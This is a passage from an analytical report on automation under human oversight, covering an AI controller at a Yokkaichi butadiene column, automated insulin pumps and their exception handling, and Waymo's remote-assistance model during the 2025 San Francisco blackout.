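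All these results depend on what the companies involved reported. Hasegawa's article comes from the supplier, and the ministries' account describes the design before direct control began. That account isn't fully independent either, because a project leader from each company had sat on a committee that drafted the government's guidelines on AI reliability. The accounts contain no information on how often the AI triggered an alarm, set off an interlock or handed control back. The long period of routine use is still some evidence that the AI worked, because the plant had to ship good butadiene and would have had little reason to keep a controller that spoiled it.

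One member of the team put the AI's reliability at 100%. The companies reported no problems in the first year, but, as with a software agent's clean record, that is weak evidence about rare failures. A year without a serious failure is fairly good evidence only that such failures happen less than once every four months on average. Equally good evidence that they happen less than once every ten years would require about 30 years without one.

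Nobody will wait that long, so the separate safety system matters a great deal. If that system fails one time in a hundred, as described above, an AI that reached a safety limit every four months would cause a dangerous failure about once in 33 years. That is much too often for most plants, and engineers can't rule it out from the published record. They would need other evidence, such as how often the process came close to a limit under the AI and under manual control.

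### Whether the column meets the guidance

The column had been under AI control for almost four years when the agencies published their advice. The advice is voluntary, but it is still a useful test of the design.

The column does well on the central point because the AI is not an LLM and makes production decisions, while separate interlocks and safety functions enforce the limits. The AI controls two valves within a set range and can be switched off. Its gradual move from simulator to advice to direct control is close to what the agencies recommend. Their advice to limit active control without a human in the loop is the hardest to reconcile with the column, since the AI moves the valves without approval. But the agencies don't advise forbidding such control, and approving each movement would bring back most of the work that the AI was meant to remove. A learned controller inside an independent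 safety system can therefore satisfy the guidance, in principle.

The plant's owner would still have to show that the safety system is actually independent, with sensors and shut-off valves that don't depend on the AI or its data. Yokogawa says that its control system works with emergency shut-off devices, but doesn't say which equipment they share at Yokkaichi. The owner would also need to know which conditions make the AI hand back control, and whether it can recognise weather or feedstock conditions it has not handled before. The published accounts also don't describe how the plant protects the AI's connection to the valves from attackers, which is a large part of the agencies' concern.

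Each new model needs fresh evidence too. The team is already building one and regards the present version as the fallback if it doesn't work. This works well if testing reveals the fault, but helps much less if the new model fails at night during a snowstorm. Chemical engineers have established ways to search for such cases, including the *hazard and operability study*, in which a team goes through the process asking what would happen if a flow were too high, too low or absent. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, clarifies how assessing an AI relates to these methods. A study team could add questions about the AI, such as what happens if it stops responding with one valve open.

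The fallback may be the weakest point. The team says it can stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system, but that system was never able to run these two valves automatically, so a skilled person set them by hand. The companies give the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for adopting AI, and with the AI setting the valves, the remaining operators no longer get the daily practice that maintained this skill. In ten years, the plant could still be able to stop the AI but have nobody on the night shift who can run the column without it.

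Regular manual shifts would be a fairly cheap remedy. Suppose the plant has five crews, and each runs the valves by hand for one eight-hour shift a month. The AI would be off about 5% of the time. If manual control uses as much extra steam as the companies report, this would raise steam use for the task by about 4%. It would also let the plant regularly compare the AI with its operators.

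## Insulin pumps that set their own doses

The operators at Yokkaichi are trained, work in shifts and can phone a colleague. When an automated insulin pump cannot continue alone, the patient, who may be a sleeping twelve-year-old, has to take over.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take sugar (glucose) from the blood, so they need to get it from injections or a pump. Too little insulin over many years damages the blood vessels, and too much can cause confusion or unconsciousness within hours. Patients usually try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L), and the share of the day they spend between those levels is their *time in range*. Doctors also use *HbA1c*, a blood test whose result is a percentage that rises with average glucose over several months.

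### The loop and its boundary

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin under the skin, with the cycle repeating every five minutes. The first such system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in September 2016. Its target glucose level was 120 mg/dL, according to diaTribe, a diabetes news site.

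In automatic mode, the 670G adjusted *background insulin* without anyone's approval. Background insulin is the small, steady supply the body needs all day. Before a meal, users had to enter the carbohydrates they were about to eat and deliver a larger dose, or *bolus*. Engineers call this arrangement a *hybrid closed loop*, with the user on the loop for background insulin and in the loop for meals.

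Reversibility is a good reason to require human approval for meal doses but not for background doses. Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. The software can only withhold later doses, and the patient can eat sugar. Suppose a woman needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour and 6 units for a plate of pasta, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. One mistaken five-minute dose of background insulin lowers it by about 4 mg/dL, which the algorithm can offset by skipping the next dose. A mistaken meal dose could lower it by 300 mg/dL, and withholding background insulin for a whole hour would offset only 50 mg/dL of that. Approving every background dose would also be impractical, especially at night.

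Two newer systems, Medtronic's 780G and Control-IQ from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, can also deliver *correction boluses* (extra doses for high glucose) without the user's approval. Users still announce meals.

### Mostly conventional algorithms

Few of these pumps clearly use a learned model. The 670G has a proportional-integral-derivative controller, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Its dose depends on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Factories have used the same kind of controller for decades. The 780G adds fuzzy logic, which turns rules of thumb such as "rather high and rising" into numbers.

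Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the insulin dose to match. CamAPS FX, an app developed in Cambridge, uses *model predictive control*. It tests possible doses on a mathematical model of the patient's glucose and picks the one with the best predicted result. Engineers wrote the equations in all these systems, although the software may adjust some of the values to suit each user.

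The Chinese manufacturer Medtrum calls its APGO algorithm "self-learning", but says only that it analyses glucose data and adapts to individual patterns (Medtrum, 2026). That could describe either a trained model or a conventional one with adjustable values. Insulin pumps are therefore weak evidence about whether people will accept learned models, but much better evidence about what users do when an automated system keeps needing their help.

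### How the 670G handed back control

The 670G had several kinds of exception, and most ended with a *fingerstick*, in which the user pricks a finger and tests a drop of blood with a separate meter.

| Exception | Possible causes | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data stop arriving | A lost radio connection or a failed sensor | Restore the connection or replace the sensor |
| Insulin stays at the maximum rate for a long time | An unannounced meal, a blocked tube, or a sensor that reads too high | Do a fingerstick and check the tube |
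| Insulin stays at the minimum rate for a long time | Exercise, an earlier overdose, or a sensor that reads too low | Do a fingerstick |
| The sensor needs calibration | Routine drift or a doubtful reading | Do a fingerstick every 12 hours, and whenever the pump requests one |
| Glucose stays too high | Any of the causes of prolonged maximum delivery | Take manual control |

For some of these exceptions, the pump could deliver a fixed, cautious rate of background insulin for a while. If the user did not solve the problem in time, the pump switched to manual mode, in which it delivered background insulin at preset rates and the user managed the rest.

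The limits on prolonged delivery make medical sense. If hours of insulin at the maximum rate have not lowered a patient's glucose, the sensor may be wrong, and more insulin would then be dangerous. Or the insulin may not be reaching her body, and she would need a new tube. The algorithm cannot tell from its own data which problem it is, but a fingerstick can help.

When a user's glucose stayed high for too long, the system switched out of automatic mode and the user had to take over. Gregory Goodwin of Boston Children's Hospital described these forced exits at a 2019 conference, according to medwireNews' *Real-world data highlight closed-loop frustrations for youth users* (2019). Patients whose glucose was often high were therefore likely to lose automation most often, although they most needed the help.

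Many interruptions came at night. *Frequency and Causes of Nocturnal Alarms in Youth and Young Adults* (2023) followed 76 young people who were starting a first-generation hybrid system. They averaged 3.3 alarms a night before automation began and 5.4 in the two weeks after. The alarms were split evenly among sensor maintenance, high or low glucose readings, the pump, and the automation itself, so about three quarters could have occurred without automatic dosing. Alarms became less frequent over the following year, but participants also used the system less, so part of the improvement may have come from people switching it off.

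Insulet's Omnipod 5, a newer system, has a gentler fallback for lost sensor data. After 20 minutes without readings, the pump delivers no more than the preset background insulin, according to clearance documents posted by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives, so a brief loss of radio signal overnight can end without the user doing anything.

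Unlike plant operators, who cannot feel the pressure in a pipe, patients can sometimes feel when their glucose is too high or too low. MiniMed, which now sells the 780G, tells users to do a fingerstick if their symptoms do not match the sensor reading. A patient who feels shaky while the screen shows a normal value has a second source of evidence, as long as she is awake and notices the symptoms.

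### Why people stopped using automatic mode

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started on the 670G at Stanford. Nearly everyone with first-week data started automatic mode, but at least 28% had stopped using it by three months and 33% by twelve. Of the 26 people who had stopped by the end, 16 gave sensor problems as the reason. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

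A study in Colorado followed 92 children and young adults for six months. They used automatic mode 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth, and 28 of them (30%) stopped using it altogether, according to Diabetes Research Connection, a research charity. Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, report that those who stopped complained about calibrations, alarms, error alerts, cost and the time the system took. The odds of stopping were 2.7 times higher for each additional percentage point of HbA1c at the start of the study.

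The Colorado group's sensor use also fell, from 80.2% to 68.1% of the time, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). Automatic mode cannot run for long without a sensor. On these averages, the young people used automatic mode for about 82% of the time they wore a sensor at the beginning and 75% at the end. Much of the overall decline therefore came from wearing the sensor less, and the rest from using automatic mode less while wearing it. In a conference abstract with a longer follow-up, Berget reported that 46 young people (49%) had stopped using automatic mode within twelve months.

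Two accounts of Goodwin's results differ. A press release, Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019), describes 83 patients, of whom 16 (19%) stopped within months. The others used automatic mode from 10% to 90% of the time. In his talk that same month, Goodwin described 93 patients and a dropout rate of 38% over varying periods. The ten extra patients cannot explain the whole difference, because even if all of them had dropped out, the rate would have been only 28%. Longer follow-up or a broader definition of dropping out might account for the rest. In both accounts, patients complained about calibrations and forced exits from automatic mode.

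The talk also compared the 38% with a 5% dropout rate in the trial that led to the 670G's approval for this age group. Trial participants are often unusually motivated and well supported, so a regulator who saw only the trial would have had little warning of the higher dropout rate in ordinary clinics.

### Systems that interrupt less

Control-IQ did much better in its main trial. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor and a pump without automatic dosing. All 168 finished the trial. Control-IQ was in automatic mode for a median of 90% of the time. Its users' time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day, and was largest around 5 a.m.

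The trial also included an unplanned test of the fallback to manual dosing. In March 2019, the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or deliver a mistaken bolus when it restarted. They suspended automatic mode for 33 people, typically for two weeks, until an update was ready. These people managed their own doses in the meantime, and the error caused no serious adverse events. Hybrid systems probably make it easier to return to manual dosing, because users practise part of it at every meal.

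Results for current devices are similar or better. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and found an average gain of almost 12 percentage points in time in range. *Long-term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* (2025) followed 111 young people, whose time in range rose from 66.9% to 76.0% when they switched to automatic mode. Their time in range did not change significantly over the next 24 months, although only 46 of them had used the system that long.

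People also seem to leave the newer systems switched on. The review *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that large groups of 780G and Control-IQ users spent a median of more than 80% of the time in automatic mode. *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) tested a pump with the APGO algorithm, and only four of 80 children and adolescents gave up pump therapy within six months, mainly because they had difficulty accepting the device.

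### Whether fewer interruptions explain the greater use

The newer systems interrupted people less, but they also had different sensors and algorithms and were used by different patients. Fewer interruptions may not be the reason people kept them on.

The patients alone can make a large difference. At the start of the Control-IQ trial, average HbA1c was 7.4%, compared with 8.7% in the Colorado study. Of the Control-IQ users who reported their income, 62% lived in households that earned at least $100,000 a year. Use also varied by age among people with the same device, the 670G. In a US study of 276 people, those under 18 used automatic mode 71% of the time and those aged 60 or over 85%, according to the limbic, a medical news site.

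Problems with a sensor can also make people stop using it, even without automatic dosing. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* describes 75 children with sensors and ordinary pumps. Over two years, 25 stopped using the sensor, seven of them because it gave too many alarms. The Control-IQ trial used a newer sensor that did not need routine fingerstick calibration, so the trial's results may be partly due to the sensor rather than to how the algorithm handled exceptions.

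The randomised FLAIR trial comes closer to a fair comparison. Its 113 adolescents and young adults each used both the 670G and its successor algorithm, so differences between patients cannot explain the results. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer algorithm gave them more time in range with fewer system alerts. *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults* reports that time above range fell by 3 percentage points without an increase in low glucose. But the successor also gave automatic correction boluses, so a user who preferred it might have liked better glucose control, fewer alerts or both.

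A cleaner test would give everyone the same sensor and dosing algorithm and randomly vary only the response to exceptions. For example, half the pumps could return to automatic mode on their own after a lost signal, and the other half could require a fingerstick first. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group still used automatic mode a year later, and how often a bad sensor reading led to a wrong dose.

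Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence that interruptions matter is what people said when they stopped. Those who stopped in the three 670G studies complained repeatedly about sensors, and in two of the studies also about calibrations. Interruptions very probably contributed to their decisions to stop, but these studies don't show how much of the later improvement came from reducing interruptions.

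### Trust, use and health

People can abandon a system without distrusting its decisions. In the study by Lal and colleagues, only three of the 26 people who stopped said they feared low glucose, the reason closest to distrust of the dosing. Most of the rest had practical complaints. In Colorado, average scores for fear of low glucose and for diabetes-related distress did not change over the six months, although 30% of participants stopped. *Evaluation of hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery system in type 1 diabetes*, by Eldib, Dhaver and colleagues, found that emotional burden and worry about low glucose fell over a year with the 670G. None of these scores measures trust in the algorithm directly.

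Parents' behaviour may be a better sign of trust. In interviews described by *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, parents of children with a closed-loop system said they were more willing to allow school trips and sleepovers. But some of these systems let parents monitor glucose remotely, so parents may have been trusting their own monitoring as much as the automated dosing.

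*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites a diverse group of adults in which 31% of those with an automated system had never turned on automatic dosing. In groups like this one, the number of pumps sold would greatly overstate how many people rely on the algorithm.

Lal and colleagues found that people who used automatic mode more had better HbA1c, but this does not prove that more use caused the benefit. Organised people could be good at both diabetes care and keeping a demanding device running. Goodwin's results are consistent with this explanation: his patients' average HbA1c returned almost to its starting level after 24 months, except in a group who used automatic mode more than 57% of the time and whom he described as "savvy and compliant". The Control-IQ trial is much stronger evidence of medical benefit, because the researchers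 assigned the system at random and counted everyone's results, including the weeks when automation was off.

### What the US regulator requires

The FDA approved the 670G as a complete system, with its own pump, sensor and meter. When it authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a category for the dosing software alone. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) defines such a controller as a device that calculates drug doses from inputs such as glucose and commands a connected pump to deliver them. The sensor and pump may come from other companies, but the FDA must normally have cleared them for this kind of use. In February 2026, for example, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its algorithm to work with an Abbott sensor for people with type 2 diabetes.

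A company can bring a new controller to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, provided that it meets a set of *special controls*. The main ones require:

- clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller, and sometimes further data after it goes on sale
- a study showing that intended users can operate it safely, and a plan for training them and their doctors
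- tests showing that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns
- safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds
- a log of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, users' acknowledgements and lost connections
- a plan that divides complaints, reports of harm and investigations among the companies whose devices are connected

These rules cover exceptions more concretely than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a way to stop a system safely but doesn't specify what should happen when a sensor drops out. The last requirement also addresses a problem that Singapore's framework leaves to contracts. If a patient receives too much insulin, three companies could blame one another, but the log should help investigators find out whose device failed.

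The FDA leaves each company to propose which doses need the user's approval and to support that proposal with clinical evidence. This flexibility allowed correction boluses to become automatic without a new rule.

None of the special controls limits how often a controller may interrupt its user or requires evidence that people keep using it. People could therefore stop using a controller that meets all of them. The logs must already record alarms and acknowledgements, so the FDA could narrow this gap with fairly little extra work by asking companies to publish the number of alarms per night and the share of users who still have automatic mode on after a year.

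### Dosing without meal announcements

The obvious next step is a *fully closed loop*, which doses for meals without the user having to announce them. But it starts late because the algorithm has to wait for glucose to rise, and the insulin then takes time to work. With a hybrid system, by contrast, users may need to take their insulin up to 15 minutes before they eat.

Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, tested a fully closed loop called CamAPS HX. Twenty-six adults used it for eight weeks and their standard insulin therapy for another eight, in random order. Their time in range was about 66% with the closed loop and 32% with standard therapy. During standard therapy, however, they wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, so the trial does not show how much better the closed loop is than a person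 who can check her glucose at any time. Many people with type 2 diabetes also still make some insulin, which makes a late dose less harmful than it would be in type 1.

For type 1 diabetes, companies are reducing the user's work in smaller steps. Medtrum's new meal feature lets users announce "lunch" or "snack" without counting carbohydrates. The company reports that in a six-month study of 95 people, those who used the feature more often had more time in range, but they chose how often to use it and may have been more attentive anyway. When a user forgets to announce a meal, the 780G can sometimes detect it and add insulin, so the software backs up the user. In November 2026, MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational, and Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* called the latest version of Control-IQ a hybrid.

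A fully closed loop would also have to recognise meals from glucose readings alone. If a faulty sensor showed a steep false rise, the algorithm might deliver insulin for a meal the user had not eaten. In a hybrid system, the user announces her meals and can catch this mistake because she knows whether she has eaten. A fully closed loop would spare her the work of announcing meals but also remove this check, so designers need tight limits on how much insulin the software may deliver in response to an unexplained rise.

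## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for help

When an insulin pump cannot continue alone, its user takes over, but a driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can, since the passenger sits in the back and may not know how to drive. If the taxi cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question over a mobile network to an employee, who may be on another continent and usually answers within seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, taxis sent more questions than employees could keep up with, and some stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer.

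### Where the taxi may drive, and who drives it

A driverless taxi's operating limits, which engineers call its *operational design domain*, include the area and types of road where it may drive, and conditions such as weather and speed. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves these limits and posts a description of them for each company. To charge for driverless rides, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, noted in a filing to the commission that a company's first application must include a map of the approved area.

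Within its limits, the taxi steers, brakes and avoids collisions without anyone's approval. People elsewhere can help it in two ways. In *remote assistance*, an employee gives the taxi information or advice while it keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over the network.

Remote driving is much more sensitive to network delay than remote advice is. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for the company's staff abroad. If one of them were driving a taxi at 30 mph (48 km/h) and a child stepped into the road, the taxi would travel 3.4 metres before she saw the child and another 3.4 metres before her command to brake arrived, even if she reacted instantly. The same delay is tolerable when an employee only explains what some traffic cones mean, because the taxi does its own braking.

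Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise and that a truck pulls over safely if nobody answers. Tesla, by contrast, lets its staff drive a taxi directly as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped taxi onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of its letter it had used the tool only in training.

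Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the companies' distinction. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that Waymo's remote staff are drivers "in a very real sense", although they do not fully operate the vehicles. He has a point whenever a taxi must wait for an answer before moving, because the employee then decides whether it goes.

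### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses the example of a taxi that approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. With details from Waymo's letter to Markey, the request runs as follows:

1. The taxi detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they close.
2. It sends a question, and software assigns the question to a free employee with the right certificate for that kind of request.
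3. The employee looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the taxi has detected. She can rewind the video to see what happened just before.
4. She indicates which lane is closed. In a harder case, she can draw a path for the taxi to consider.
5. The taxi compares her answer with its current sensor data, then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.
6. The employee returns to the pool and waits for a question from any other taxi.

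Meanwhile, the taxi keeps analysing the scene. Waymo says its taxis resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. In one Waymo video, a taxi receives a suggested route but waits because a cyclist is about to cross it, then sets off once the road is clear. If a taxi still cannot continue, it stops, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

This reverses the roles in Google's first cooling system, where the AI gave advice and people decided whether to follow it. The vehicle's final check is valuable because the employee may be looking at a scene that has already changed, but it catches some mistakes better than others. The taxi can detect a cyclist and refuse a path that the employee draws through them, but it has little basis for correcting her if she names the wrong lane as closed, because it asked for help when it couldn't tell which lane was closed.

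The arrangement also depends on the taxi detecting that it needs help. If it misclassifies a closed lane as open, it will not ask staff about the lane.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and cross when it is their turn. In some cases, however, a taxi sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer before moving. Waymo describes these answers as advice, but for these requests the staff were in effect approving the taxi's next move.

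The sequence below comes from Waymo's filing, except for the first complaint, which Lightsource reports.

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals go dark |
| About 2:30 pm | Someone complains to the city about a stalled Waymo taxi at a dark signal |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling taxis because its own depots are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
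| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park or recall its taxis |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power. It told the commission that its taxis had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The resident's early complaint about a stalled taxi suggests otherwise, although that taxi may have stalled for another reason.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which total at least 53 hours. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both give more than 1,500 as the number of stalled taxis, but only 829 Waymo taxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so many must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, but the count also excludes waits of less than two minutes. In more than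 96% of cases the taxi eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

City officials told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that stalled taxis had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA's account. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was meant to be a backup for dealing with stuck taxis, but it failed at the same time as the remote assistance.

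Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts at first suspected the taxis had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave a different explanation. The company's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to the fleet's current size.

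Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because each taxi correctly followed a cautious rule, and the company was responsible for checking that it had enough staff to make the rule workable.

### When every taxi asks at once

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a fleet has 1,000 taxis, each taxi makes one request an hour, and each answer takes an employee 30 seconds. Answering them would take 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 staff-hours, every hour. Requests arrive at random, so the company would need some spare staff, but with 17 people on duty, more than 99% of requests would reach someone immediately.

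Then the power fails, and every taxi needs a confirmation every three minutes of driving. Answering them all promptly would take 167 staff-hours every hour, about ten times what the company has.

The 17 employees can answer 2,040 requests an hour, enough to keep about 102 taxis moving while the other 898 stand still. Each taxi waits about 26 minutes for an answer, drives for three minutes and stops at another dark signal. The queue would reach 898 taxis about three minutes after the power cut, and would then stop growing only because waiting taxis send no new requests.

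A test with one taxi would not reveal the problem, because an employee would always be free and the taxi would wait 30 seconds at each signal, which is slow but safe. The rule fails in a fleet because the taxis share their staff and the blackout makes them all ask for help at the same time. Doubling the staff to 34 would keep only about 204 taxis moving. If each taxi needed help only twice an hour, the original 17 people could keep nearly the whole fleet on the road.

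Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 taxis, or about 23 per 1,000. This is similar to the staffing in the illustration, but it isn't enough to work out how long Waymo's taxis waited in December. Waymo treats its request rates as a trade secret, and its filing doesn't include the number of confirmation requests or the waiting times.

Pictures from that evening show some stalled Waymo taxis blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. An employee who answers one taxi's question and then returns to the pool can't easily plan that order.

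The expected-cost rule for reviewing a software agent's actions counts delay as a drawback of review. When remote staff answer within seconds, asking them for confirmation at a dark traffic signal causes little delay. During the blackout, the same request caused much longer delays, which also affected a patient waiting for an ambulance.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its taxis more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The company also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and improved its ability to add staff in a major incident.

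The first change is probably the most useful, for the reason the illustration gives. It also removes a human check that Waymo once considered necessary, and the company hasn't published how often that check stopped a taxi from making a dangerous crossing. If it almost never did, the check mostly caused delay.

The alert applies to the cause of the last failure, but an earthquake or flood could produce a surge of different questions, or cut the mobile network so that no questions get through. Waymo says a taxi without a connection can still find somewhere to pull over, although hundreds of taxis in the same few streets might not all find a space.

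Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, described a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of taxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. The number of taxis in service therefore depends partly on how many staff are free. This would cover unpredicted surges if the company acts early. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after the surge began, and in the illustration, most of the fleet would have been stuck long before that.

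At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how many staff the company had added or when its capacity would increase. They also would not commit to connecting Waymo's software to the fire department's notices about areas to avoid.

### When pulling over did the harm

During the blackout, the fallback of standing still caused harm. Singapore's advice to deny an action when nobody answers would have had the same result. An automatic response that moves the car can also cause harm. In October 2023, a taxi operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The taxi dragged the pedestrian because it was programmed to pull over after a collision.

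Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because it clears the lane and makes a second crash less likely. But it is safe only if nobody is under the vehicle or caught against it. The right fallback depends on the situation at that moment, as it does in a running chemical plant, and the sensors and software may be least reliable at assessing that situation in a collision.

A person who looked at the cameras before the taxi moved might have prevented the injury from getting worse. On a quiet city street, waiting half a minute for that check is a minor delay compared with the possible harm, so requiring human approval seems worthwhile there. On a fast road, the case for waiting is weaker because a stationary taxi may be hit from behind.

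Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its taxis alert remote staff to a possible collision within about 100 milliseconds but are designed to pull over with or without confirmation. The company didn't explain in the letter how a taxi first checks that nobody is underneath.

### How regulators responded

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the collision. The CPUC later required companies to report *stoppage events*, after a long discussion prompted by the accident, according to Teslarati. Companies must also report any collision to the commission and the federal road safety agency within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

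Waymo at first refused to disclose how many stoppages its taxis had during the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figures three weeks later but reserved the right to keep its regular reports confidential.

Under AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, firefighters and police officers who call the hotline must be able to reach a human at the company within 30 seconds. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2026. The 53-minute wait in December was more than 100 times as long. The limit covers calls from emergency workers but not requests for help from taxis. Even a quick answer may not clear the street, because San Francisco's fire department says remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled taxi.

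In December 2025, the California DMV announced that it was writing rules to hold remote drivers and assistants to high standards of "safety, accountability, and responsiveness", according to Awesome Capital's *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). A state Senate bill, SB 1246, would add requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and manual override systems, according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco blackout showed the need to regulate remote operation, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

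On 1 March 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. In June, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that the state would require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of driverless fleets.

Regulators can also change the operating limits. In August 2026, the CPUC (2026) approved a wider service area for Waymo, covering more of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and adding Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, after which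 Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

A ban like this is a sensible use of operating limits because it stops the activity that caused concern while letting the taxis keep running on city streets. It will last until Waymo shows that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The repeated incidents also show how hard it is to judge readiness for a new kind of road. In January, Waymo had argued that an experienced company shouldn't have to recertify its service each time its limits change. It had driven autonomously on freeways for years before offering rides there, so the further 30 days of driving that the commission requires of newcomers might not have revealed the problem.

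### What the crash figures can show

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers under statistically comparable conditions. According to Nusca, it reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026.

These differences are large and span a long distance, so small errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain them. However, Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the human figures match where and when its taxis drive. The total also combines several software versions and types of road. A taxi could be much safer than a human driver across a whole city and still be dangerous near freeway construction.

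Deaths are harder to judge because, as at Yokkaichi, even a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If human drivers average one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would still have about a 7% chance of driving 270 million miles without one.

The figures also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. If a taxi holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the company's count doesn't include it, even if the delay harms the patient. To include such harm, a company would have to report how long its taxis blocked emergency crews, which Waymo declined to tell the supervisors.

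### Riders and other road users

Waymo provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026 and more than half a million by November, so the blackout clearly did not drive most customers away. The growth is good evidence that people rely on the service but weaker evidence that they trust it, because the company also added cars and territory, and some people may ride because a taxi is cheap or close by.

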